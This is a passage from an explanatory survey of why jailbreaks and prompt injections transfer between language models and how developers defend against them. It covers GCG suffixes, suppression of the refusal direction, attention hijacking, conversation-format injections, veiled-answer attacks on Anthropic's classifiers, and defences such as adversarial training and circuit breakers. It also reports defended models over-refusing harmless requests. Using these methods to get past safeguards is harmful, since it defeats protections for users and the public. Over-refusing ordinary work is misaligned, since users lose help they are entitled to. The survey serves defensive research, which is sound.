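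Success also depends on the target model, and newer models have often resisted attacks better. In 2023 the four strings succeeded on 47.9% of requests to Claude 1 but only 2.1% to Claude 2, although Zou and colleagues suspected that a filter in Claude's chat interface had helped. In the competition's reruns, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The older model was at a disadvantage because 344 of the attacks had already worked on it. But even if all 344 worked again, about 37% of the remaining attacks must have worked too, which is still more than twice the newer model's rate. These models are now old, but companies still test new ones this way. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a prompt injection test from the same Gray Swan arena among the outside checks before release.

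The source model's robustness may explain why Meade's results differ so much from the competition's. In the competition, the attacks that transferred best were those that had succeeded against a robust model. GCG rarely produces such attacks, because its search tends to fail on robust models. Most working GCG suffixes therefore come from weak models, and the matrix suggests that attacks from weak models are the least likely to work on robust ones. The 2023 transfer from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 is an exception, possibly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers.

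CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026), which introduces a podcast interview with Matt Fredrikson, refers to jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". It cites no study or figures. Fredrikson, who heads Gray Swan, is an author of both the 2023 suffix paper and the 2026 competition paper, and the description matches the 2023 paper. Those suffixes came from open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and worked on leading commercial chatbots of the time at rates from 2.1% to 86.6%. The competition gives little support for the same claim about later systems. Its attacks from Qwen3 VL, which is open but not small, worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

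## Why attacks transfer

Companies train their models separately, so it isn't obvious why a text that breaks one would break another. An explanation of transfer also has to cover why it sometimes fails. In the 2026 competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on weaker models, but Dziemian and colleagues found that none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Researchers have looked for causes in the training data, in the signal that makes a model refuse, in how suffixes draw a model's attention, and in how similarly two models represent text. Most of this work needs access to a model's internals, so it covers open models, many with fewer than ten billion parameters.

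### Patterns in the training data

The first explanation comes from research on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that classifiers learn any pattern that predicts the right label, including faint ones that people can't see and that a small change to the image can reverse. Two classifiers trained on similar data would learn many of the same faint patterns, so one change could fool both.

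The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.5 for a faint texture, and an attacker can lower it by 0.8 on every image. The average under attack is −0.3, so the texture is useful but not robust. A classifier that relies on it will be accurate on ordinary images but easy to fool.

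To test the idea, the researchers altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier saw the wrong class, then stored the image under that wrong label. A picture of a dog, for example, might be changed invisibly and labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. It would have learned nothing useful if the changes had been meaningless quirks of the first classifier.

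In a harder version, each class was given its own fixed wrong label, so all dogs were labeled as cats, for instance. Learning from what a person could see in the pictures would now lead to wrong answers, yet the new classifier still got 43.7% right. It can only have learned this from the invisible changes.

This experiment changes the training data and measures the effect, so it is strong evidence that brittle patterns exist and that classifiers use them. The evidence that these patterns cause transfer is weaker, because it is a correlation across five types of network. Ilyas and colleagues trained each type on the altered images, and the types that learned most were also fooled most often by the first classifier's adversarial examples. They say that adversarial examples may also have other causes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that robust and non-robust features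 are entangled, so the division is less clean than the definitions suggest.

The trigger words that Wallace's group found in 2019 exploited a similar shortcut in text. It is less clear how this idea applies to a chatbot's refusals, where there is no set limit on what counts as a small change.

Brittle patterns could explain why attacks transfer more easily from robust models to weak ones. A robust classifier relies less on these patterns, so an attack that exploits only them would fail against it. Any attack that succeeds must change something that weaker classifiers also use. This explanation is a guess, because Ilyas and colleagues measured transfer only between ordinary classifiers.

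### The refusal direction

Inside a language model, each token has an activation, a list of often thousands of numbers that every layer updates. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of the activation that controls refusal. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

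r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

The result is a direction in activation space. The researchers calculated candidate directions at many layers and token positions and kept the one that affected refusals most.

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed a direction associated with refusal from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Because these are interventions, they show that the direction affects refusal in these models rather than merely accompanying it. Arditi and colleagues note that it might represent something other than refusal, such as danger.

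A suffix could therefore work by weakening the activation along this direction. The researchers tested this with one suffix on one model, Qwen 1.8B. Across 128 harmful requests, the suffix lowered the activation to about its level on harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They defined three quantities, in which v is the refusal direction, a is the activation for the request alone, and a′ is the activation for the request with a suffix:

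- Refusal connectivity is a·v, the strength of the refusal signal before the attack.
- Suffix push is a·v − a′·v, the amount by which the suffix weakens that signal.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of a′ − a at right angles to v, which measures how much else the suffix changes.

In a hypothetical model with two numbers per activation and a refusal direction of (1, 0), a suffix moves a request's activation from (4, 1) to (1, 3). The refusal connectivity is 4, the suffix push is 4 − 1 = 3, and the orthogonal shift is 3 − 1 = 2.

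Ball and colleagues used GCG on four models, making 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 cases per model. A language model judged the replies, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

A regression then estimated how much the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), change when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. It also included how similar in meaning the new request is to the one the suffix was made for, measured from the model's activations.

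| Change in log-odds of success | Suffix push | Refusal connectivity | Orthogonal shift | Similarity of the two requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.04 | −1.46 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 13B | 3.45 | −4.83 | −0.78 | −0.05 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.62 | −1.47 | −0.28 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.03 | −0.26 (not significant) | 0.57 | 0.25 |

On Qwen, these estimates give a success rate of about 3% when every quantity is at its average, and 39% when the push is one standard deviation larger. On Llama 3.2, the same change raises the rate only from 0.1% to 0.4%. The push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request's refusal connectivity mattered more.

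The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. When considered alone, a larger shift was associated with greater attack success on all four models, but on Vicuna and Llama 2 the association became negative once the regression included the other quantities.

Similarity in meaning alone accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success on every model. This is consistent with tests by Meade's group, in which suffixes made for one set of requests also worked on sets about other subjects.

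Most of these results are correlations. A model that is about to comply should already have a weak refusal signal, so a large push away from refusal may partly be a sign of a successful attack rather than a cause of it. Ball's group also ran some interventions, which changed success rates in the predicted direction, but only by a small amount. The results don't explain why a suffix found on one model should push a different model away from refusal.

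The researchers tested transfer between only one pair of models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder of the two to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. The refusal direction suggests a simple explanation. Suppose each suffix pushes both models equally far along this direction, away from refusal, and Qwen stops refusing after a push of 2 but Llama 3.2 only after a push of 5. Then every suffix that jailbreaks Llama 3.2 will also jailbreak Qwen, but a suffix with a push of 3 will jailbreak only Qwen.

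The test can't confirm this, because Qwen is also easier to jailbreak with its own suffixes. The whole difference might come from Qwen being a weak target, whichever model the suffixes come from. Qwen's suffixes also succeeded so rarely on Llama 3.2 that the regression showed no significant effects in that direction.

Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them has a similar effect. Later work summarised in *Minionese* (2026) finds that refusal spans several dimensions and that a separate direction represents harmfulness, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. If refusal has several parts, a suffix that suppresses the necessary parts in one model might not suppress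 those needed in another. This could explain some failures to transfer, but it is untested.

### Suffixes that capture attention

Arditi's group also examined how the suffix weakened the refusal signal. In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, information passes between tokens only through attention heads, which work in parallel and let each token draw on earlier tokens to different degrees. In Qwen 1.8B, the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally draw on the request. When the suffix was added, they drew on it instead, and their contribution to refusal fell sharply.

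In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied why some suffixes work on far more requests than others. They tested 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each made for a single request. Most worked on more than 2% of 741 harmful requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

The researchers first traced the suffix's effect to the few chat template tokens just before the model's reply. When they blocked the flow of information from the suffix to these tokens, attacks that had worked almost always failed, while blocking other routes only occasionally stopped them. They also took pairs of attacks on the same request, one successful and one failed, and copied the attention output at these tokens from the successful attack to the failed one. In most of the 300 pairs, the failed attack then succeeded.

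A further intervention weakened the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's text to these tokens. The test set was chosen so that about 60% of the attacks worked, and the intervention cut that rate to between 9% and 24% on three small models. The models lost little general ability.

To measure how far a suffix dominates, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output t at the last template token into the parts contributed by each stretch of text. If s is the suffix's part, its score is

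D = (s·t) / (t·t)

The scores of all the parts add up to 1. If the suffix contributes (3, 0) and the request contributes (0, 1), then t is (3, 1), the suffix scores 9/10 and the request scores 1/10. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other kinds of suffix in the test, including a handwritten jailbreak.

Across 350 suffixes, those with higher scores tended to be more universal, meaning they worked on more requests. The rank correlation was 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest. The trend remained when the researchers measured the scores only on attempts that the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful attacks.

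A suffix may suppress refusal by capturing attention. If the last tokens of the prompt attend little to the harmful request, the model is less likely to refuse it. This would explain why one suffix works on many requests and why their meaning has so little effect on whether it works.

The evidence on attention capture is less informative about transfer between models, because Ben-Tov and colleagues tested each suffix only on the model it was made for. If robust models are harder to distract, a suffix that distracts one might also distract a less robust model, but their experiments don't test this. Attention capture seems unlikely to be the main cause of transfer between models, since handwritten jailbreaks captured less attention than GCG suffixes, yet readable attacks often transfer better. *SoK* (2026), a survey that also compares attacks directly, found strong transfer from some jailbreaks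 that reword the request.

### Similar representations

Transfer may also depend on how similarly two models represent text in general. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They checked whether two models agree on which texts are alike, because they couldn't compare the activations directly. Different models can produce lists of activations of different lengths, and the same position in two lists can mean different things.

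The researchers gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others whose activations were closest to it in that model. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If two models agree on 50 of every 100 neighbours, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The instructions are harmless so that refusal does not affect the measure.

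The researchers then gave each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests, and collected ten replies to each. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A prompt's strength is its average score on the source model, and a prompt succeeds on the target model if its best reply there scores at least 0.5. To measure how well strength predicts transfer, they calculated the chance that a prompt that succeeds on the target is stronger than one that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 means strength predicts transfer no better than guessing.

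Across the 380 ordered pairs of the 20 models, an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on the other better when the two models were more similar. No pair with high similarity had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similarity doesn't seem to be necessary for it. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these, and three were versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

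To test whether similar representations cause transfer, Angell and colleagues trained three models to imitate other models on harmless questions. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14, and jailbreaks transferred better from the imitators to the models they imitated. This is better evidence than the correlation, but imitation may change more than the representations, and the gains in transfer didn't closely track the gains in similarity during training.

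Similarity can't explain why transfer between two models is easier in one direction, because similarity is the same in both directions. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions of transfer, which hides any difference between them. Jailbreak strength might explain the asymmetry, since a prompt that gets high scores on a robust model is probably stronger than one that gets the same scores on a weak model.

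The place where an attack enters the model also matters. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, considered two networks that give the same output for every input but whose internal activations differ by a rotation. Any input that fools one must also fool the other. A change made directly to the activations works on both only if it points the right way in each. For a random rotation and activations of H numbers, the best such change for the first network has an average effect on the second of only about

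√(2/(πH))

of its original size. With H = 4,096, that is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

The experiments agree with the theory, even though real models differ by more than a rotation. Gupta's group jailbroke language models with learned lists of numbers inserted directly into the network instead of text. These attacks often worked on other versions of the same small Llama model, whose activations were nearly identical, but almost never on independently developed models. *One Leak Away* (2025) similarly finds that the activations of Llama 2 7B predict, with about 75% accuracy, which jailbreaks will work on a version tuned from it, although this is only a correlation.

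The image attacks in Schaeffer's 2024 tests probably failed to transfer because each model's connector has its own way of converting an image into numbers that enter the language model directly. An adversarial image is therefore more like a change to the model's activations than like text. This explanation doesn't account for the results of Gupta's group, who attacked the same kind of model with text suffixes. A single suffix could succeed 0% of the time on one model that wasn't used to find it and 100% of the time on another.

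### Shared data or a shared training run

Models that fail on the same attacks often share both training data and an original set of weights, so it is hard to tell which matters. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They pretrained three models from scratch on each of 25 datasets, then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. This produced 150 models with a billion parameters each. They sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt. For every pair of models, they calculated how well these rates matched across prompts.

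| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 |

Using the same data raised the correlation by only 0.03, while using the same run raised it by a further 0.17. Even when the researchers repeated a run with the same starting weights and data in the same order, the correlation was only 0.844, because tiny differences in hardware calculations can build up during training.

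This result is evidence against shared data as the main reason two models break on the same prompts. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because different datasets may contain many of the same patterns, and all 150 models had the same safety training. The result fits the representation account better, since two models from the same run start safety training with identical weights.

The strongest jailbreaks still worked widely. Chang and colleagues found that the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another training run on the same data, and 92% as often on a model trained on different data. The ranking of attacks was less stable. The best of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs from different training runs on the same data, compared with 67% of pairs from the same run.

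The data did account for about 49% of the differences between models in how often they broke, although this estimate is very uncertain (the range is 12% to 70%). A model's overall resistance and its particular weak points may therefore have different causes. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 VL is at least partly a difference in overall resistance, which a measure of similarity can't capture.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the main measure counts any reply that isn't a refusal, even a useless one. The automatic judge also missed many refusals. The average non-refusal rate was 52.8% by its labels, and a check by hand reduced this to 27.8%. Two of the researchers also labelled replies from four models themselves and found the same gap between models from the same run and models from different runs.

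### Injections against agents

The refusal direction is a weaker explanation for the competition's attacks on agents. An instruction to mark an email as read is harmless in itself, so there may be no refusal for the attack to suppress.

*CounterSteer* (2026) finds that most of the injections that transferred to two unrelated models imitated the format of the conversation, and that the same injections worked on both models far more often than chance would predict. This fits the earlier evidence that models can mistake text for the user's if it sounds like the user. Models from different companies might share this weakness because they all have to learn who is speaking from the same kinds of cues.

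It could also explain the asymmetry. If robust models are better at telling speakers apart, an injection convincing enough to fool one would usually fool a weaker model too. Testing this on Opus 4.5 would require its internal activations, which are not public.

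## Defences learned from examples of attacks

Developers can make a model more robust through adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training and teaching it to handle the attacks they find. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a paper on image classifiers, gave this method its standard mathematical form.

### Training against the worst input

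Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average error L small over examples x with correct labels y. Adversarial training lets an attacker alter each example first:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as shifting every pixel by at most ε. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is training the model on the altered examples. In practice, the software attacks a batch of examples, adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered versions, and then repeats the process on the next batch with the new weights.

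Training on a fixed list of old attacks may not reduce a model's worst-case error. Suppose an attacker can disguise a request in three ways, on which the model's errors are 3, 2 and 4, and the developer's list contains only the first two. Training might cut those two errors to 0.1 but leave the third, and so the worst case, at 4. Repeating the search for attacks after each update would find the third disguise. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem in *Constitutional Classifiers*. When Anthropic researchers fine-tuned models on successful attacks, the resistance did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to code.

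If the inner maximum, the highest loss that any allowed change to an image can cause, is small, no allowed change can fool the model. But a gradient search may miss the worst change. Mądry's group checked this by restarting their search 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, so the search was probably finding something close to the worst case. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their network for handwritten digits still classified more than 89% of images correctly, and their network for small colour photographs classified 46% correctly.

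Adversarial training is less reassuring for text because there is no agreed set S of allowed changes to a prompt. GCG is also inconsistent and slow, which is a problem when training needs thousands of attacks.

### GCG in the training loop

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, introduced R2D2, a method that makes GCG fast enough to use during training. Finding one suffix from scratch took about 20 minutes on an A100 data-centre chip, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks and continues to improve them as the model changes. In each round, it draws eight attacks from the pool, runs five GCG steps on each against the current model, and then updates the model. Every 50 rounds, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

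A run of 500 rounds therefore needs 20,000 GCG steps, instead of the two million needed to run a fresh 500-step search for every attack drawn. Even with this reduction, training a seven-billion-parameter model took 16 hours on eight A100s.

The update combines three losses. If t is the agreeing opening that GCG aims for and r is a fixed refusal, the first two are

away loss = −log(1 − P(t | x))

toward loss = −log P(r | x)

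The away loss is 2.30 when the model gives the agreeing opening a probability of 0.9, and 0.11 when the probability is 0.1. The third loss comes from ordinary training on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful.

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B, which were then among the most robust open models. R2D2 also made every other attack in the benchmark less successful, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP, whose prompts are readable. *HarmBench* concludes that training may need to include several different kinds of attack.

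Training with R2D2 also made the model refuse some harmless requests. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) show in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that the model refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it was phrased as a polite question, and that it treated harmful requests the same way. Nearly all the harmful requests in the training data were commands, and the model had partly learned to refuse commands. Common knowledge benchmarks don't reveal this because they leave out the chat template, which real conversations include.

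### Perturbing numbers instead of words

GCG is slow because it has to choose among whole tokens. A developer with the weights can instead alter a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Xhonneux and colleagues do this in a method called CAT. For each harmful request, they take ten gradient steps that shift the embeddings to make a harmful reply more likely, and then train the model to refuse despite the shift. They limit the shift to 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding.

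The altered embeddings usually match no real token, so no user could type them. Training models to resist them still helped against text attacks in these tests. On versions of the same model, PAIR's success rate was 10% after CAT and 40% after R2D2. Fine-tuning another model in the same way but without the embedding attacks didn't improve its robustness, so the gains came from the attacks rather than the extra training. Phi-3-mini, a small model, resisted every attack after training with a variant called CAPO, but the test had only 40 requests. Even with no successes in 40 independent cases, the true success rate could be about 7%.

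Xhonneux's group reported a saving of at least 299 times, counted in passes through the network. The practical saving is probably smaller, because a chip can process many of GCG's candidates in parallel. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer hours of chip time.

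Sheshadri and colleagues' method, latent adversarial training (LAT), perturbs the activations deeper in the network, at four evenly spaced layers. They reasoned that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so a small perturbation there can stand in for many different wordings. On Llama 3 8B, they combined LAT with embedding attacks and ordinary refusal training. GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9% and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. Refusal training alone lowered GCG's rate to 3.9% but raised PAIR's to 14.3%. The combined training reduced the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers still found prompts by hand that jailbroke the model.

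Some theory supports training on weaker attacks than the model will face. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which training on short suffixes protects against quadratically longer ones. Doubling the suffix length used in training would then quadruple the length the model can resist. The result does not cover attacks that rewrite the whole request instead of adding a suffix.

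### Circuit breakers

A different approach tries to stop the model from producing harmful text however the attacker asks for it. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains on harmful and harmless text and needs no attack search. If h is the activation that the original model computes for a piece of text and h′ is the activation after training, the method lowers

max(0, cos(h′, h)) on harmful text, and ‖h′ − h‖ on harmless text

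The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns activations away from their old direction when the model starts to write something harmful, and leaves them almost unchanged otherwise. For example, an activation of (1, 0) might become (0, 5), which makes the cosine 0. Later layers can then no longer use the activation as before, so the reply usually breaks down. The first term does not limit the new activation's size, and the paper reports that this size often grew dramatically.

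Circuit breakers cut GCG's success rate from 88.7% to 11.2% on a Mistral model and from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3 8B. The circuit breakers paper also tested using a probe on the unmodified model's activations to halt harmful replies. The better of two probes cut the rates to 14.6% and 9.1%, achieving most of the benefit without retraining the model. Nasr and colleagues later defeated circuit breakers with adaptive attacks.

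### The same attacks on each method

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on 100 harmful requests. MixAT (2025) adds some GCG attacks to embedding perturbation, and DAT is their own method. The "inpainting" prompts come from a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing parts of a text. Given a harmful answer, it fills in a prompt that would naturally lead to it. The last column shows how often the model complied with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

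| Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT (embeddings) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT (activations) | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
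| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Every defence worked well against GCG and PAIR, but all except DAT failed against inpainting, which produces fluent and varied prompts. All the adversarial training methods also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Circuit breakers appear to avoid this problem, but their training data included the test used for the last column, so that figure is weak evidence.

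DAT trains on 1,600 inpainting prompts and perturbs their embeddings as CAT does. Without the perturbation, inpainting succeeded on 23% of requests and Best-of-N on 88%. In a separate test, using 16 varied prompts for each harmful behaviour instead of 1 cut inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. However, DAT's training data and its hardest test both came from inpainting. Its lead therefore shows that a developer can train against this kind of attack once it is known, but is weaker evidence of robustness to new kinds.

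### Training agents to ignore injections

To resist indirect prompt injection, a model has to learn whose instructions count, not just which requests are harmful.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), researchers at OpenAI proposed that models give priority to the developer's system prompt, then the user's messages, then text returned by tools. They used a language model to generate training examples in which a lower-ranked text contains an instruction. The correct response follows the instruction if it fits what the higher-ranked text asks for, and carries on as though it weren't there if it conflicts. After this training, GPT-3.5 was much more robust, including to kinds of attack left out of the examples, but it also refused some harmless requests.

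SecAlign, which Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on pairs of answers. An example might contain a user's request to summarise a document and, inside the document, a planted instruction to print a certain word. The good answer g is the summary, and the bad answer b prints the word. No one has to label them, because the software that planted the instruction already knows which answer obeys it. Training then lowers

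−log σ( β [ log (P_new(g) / P_old(g)) − log (P_new(b) / P_old(b)) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the new model favours g over b more than the old one did. Chen's group reported success rates below 10% for a range of injections, some of them much more sophisticated than those in training. A later version of SecAlign was nevertheless among the defences that Nasr's group broke.

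Companies now use reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes training Claude on simulated web pages containing injections and rewarding it for recognising the instructions and not complying. Separate filters scan all untrusted content entering the model's context and change how the model behaves if they find an attack. With both in place, an automated attacker that made up to 100 attempts per environment had a success rate of about 1% against Claude Opus 4.5, which is no longer a current model. Anthropic calls this rate a meaningful risk.

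OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. This training is closer to the min-max formula because GPT-Red kept learning as the models it attacked improved. The trained attacker replaces the gradient search in the inner maximum and, like any search, can miss the worst input.

### Constitutional Classifiers

A filter is a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs. A developer can retrain it without changing the model and can focus it on a few dangerous subjects. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025. They protect against universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma's group focused on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert trying to build such a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions in a row, which a trick that works only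 once would not provide.

The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category. Software then translates and paraphrases them and puts them into known jailbreak formats, and another model writes new attacks based on descriptions of existing techniques. The classifiers also train on harmless text from contractors to learn what to let through. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and generates new data.

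One classifier reads the user's input and another reads the model's output. After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if the score crosses a threshold. This lets users see an answer as the model writes it, but one high score ends the reply even if later text would have shown it to be harmless. During training, the researchers gradually switched to judging each position by the highest score so far, which matches how the classifier works in use.

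Anthropic then invited 405 people to break a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them were active, and participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When an answer had to match the full detail of the unprotected model's, the most successful participant succeeded on six questions across all their reports.

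The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for it to be deployed. Sharma's group built a second version with a longer list of permitted content, smaller classifiers and new thresholds. Of 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts using techniques absent from the data augmentation, 86% succeeded against the model alone and under 5% succeeded with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

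These two sets of results come from different systems. Human attackers tested the version that refused nearly half of all traffic, while the researchers tested the more practical version only on a prepared set of attacks. They also chose the practical version's thresholds to catch as many of their own jailbreak attempts as possible, which may make the automated result slightly better than it would be on new attempts.

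It is clearer that most of the protection came from the classifiers themselves. On a sample of participants' prompts, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, 14% after safety training, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The starting rate is low partly because participants had reworded the questions so much that the answers were no longer useful.

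Sharma and colleagues also considered how much partial success would help an attacker. If a project has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the attacker can't fill a gap some other way. The researchers present their version of the calculation as an illustration, not an estimate.

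### The 2026 version

Further testing found universal jailbreaks against the first generation of classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some attacks scattered a request through a longer text and others got the model to answer in veiled language. The output classifier did not receive the question, so it could not always interpret a veiled answer. Such disguises also make the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The difference between the two suggests that an attacker could find disguises that reduce capability less.

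Cunningham's group replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the question. This increased compute by half. To reduce it, they put another classifier in front, which uses less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because it doesn't refuse anything by itself.

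In the final design the first stage is a linear probe, which computes

p(harmful) = σ(w·a + b)

from activations a that the protected model has already produced. For a model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combined its score with that of a larger classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

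In tests of these systems, people tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Cost relative to first generation | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
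| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and well supported. If the first generation added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, as the 2025 paper found, the new system would add roughly 1%. The new system's refusal rate is 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first-generation system. They compare it with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which makes the reduction look larger.

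Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours of testing. The evidence that it is more robust than the others is thin, though, because it rests on a count of one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the first generation's rate, that many attempts would yield 3.7 on average, but would yield one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, and the tests did not all use the same questions or payments. Paid participants found no universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the bounty programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

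### Defences that react to attacks

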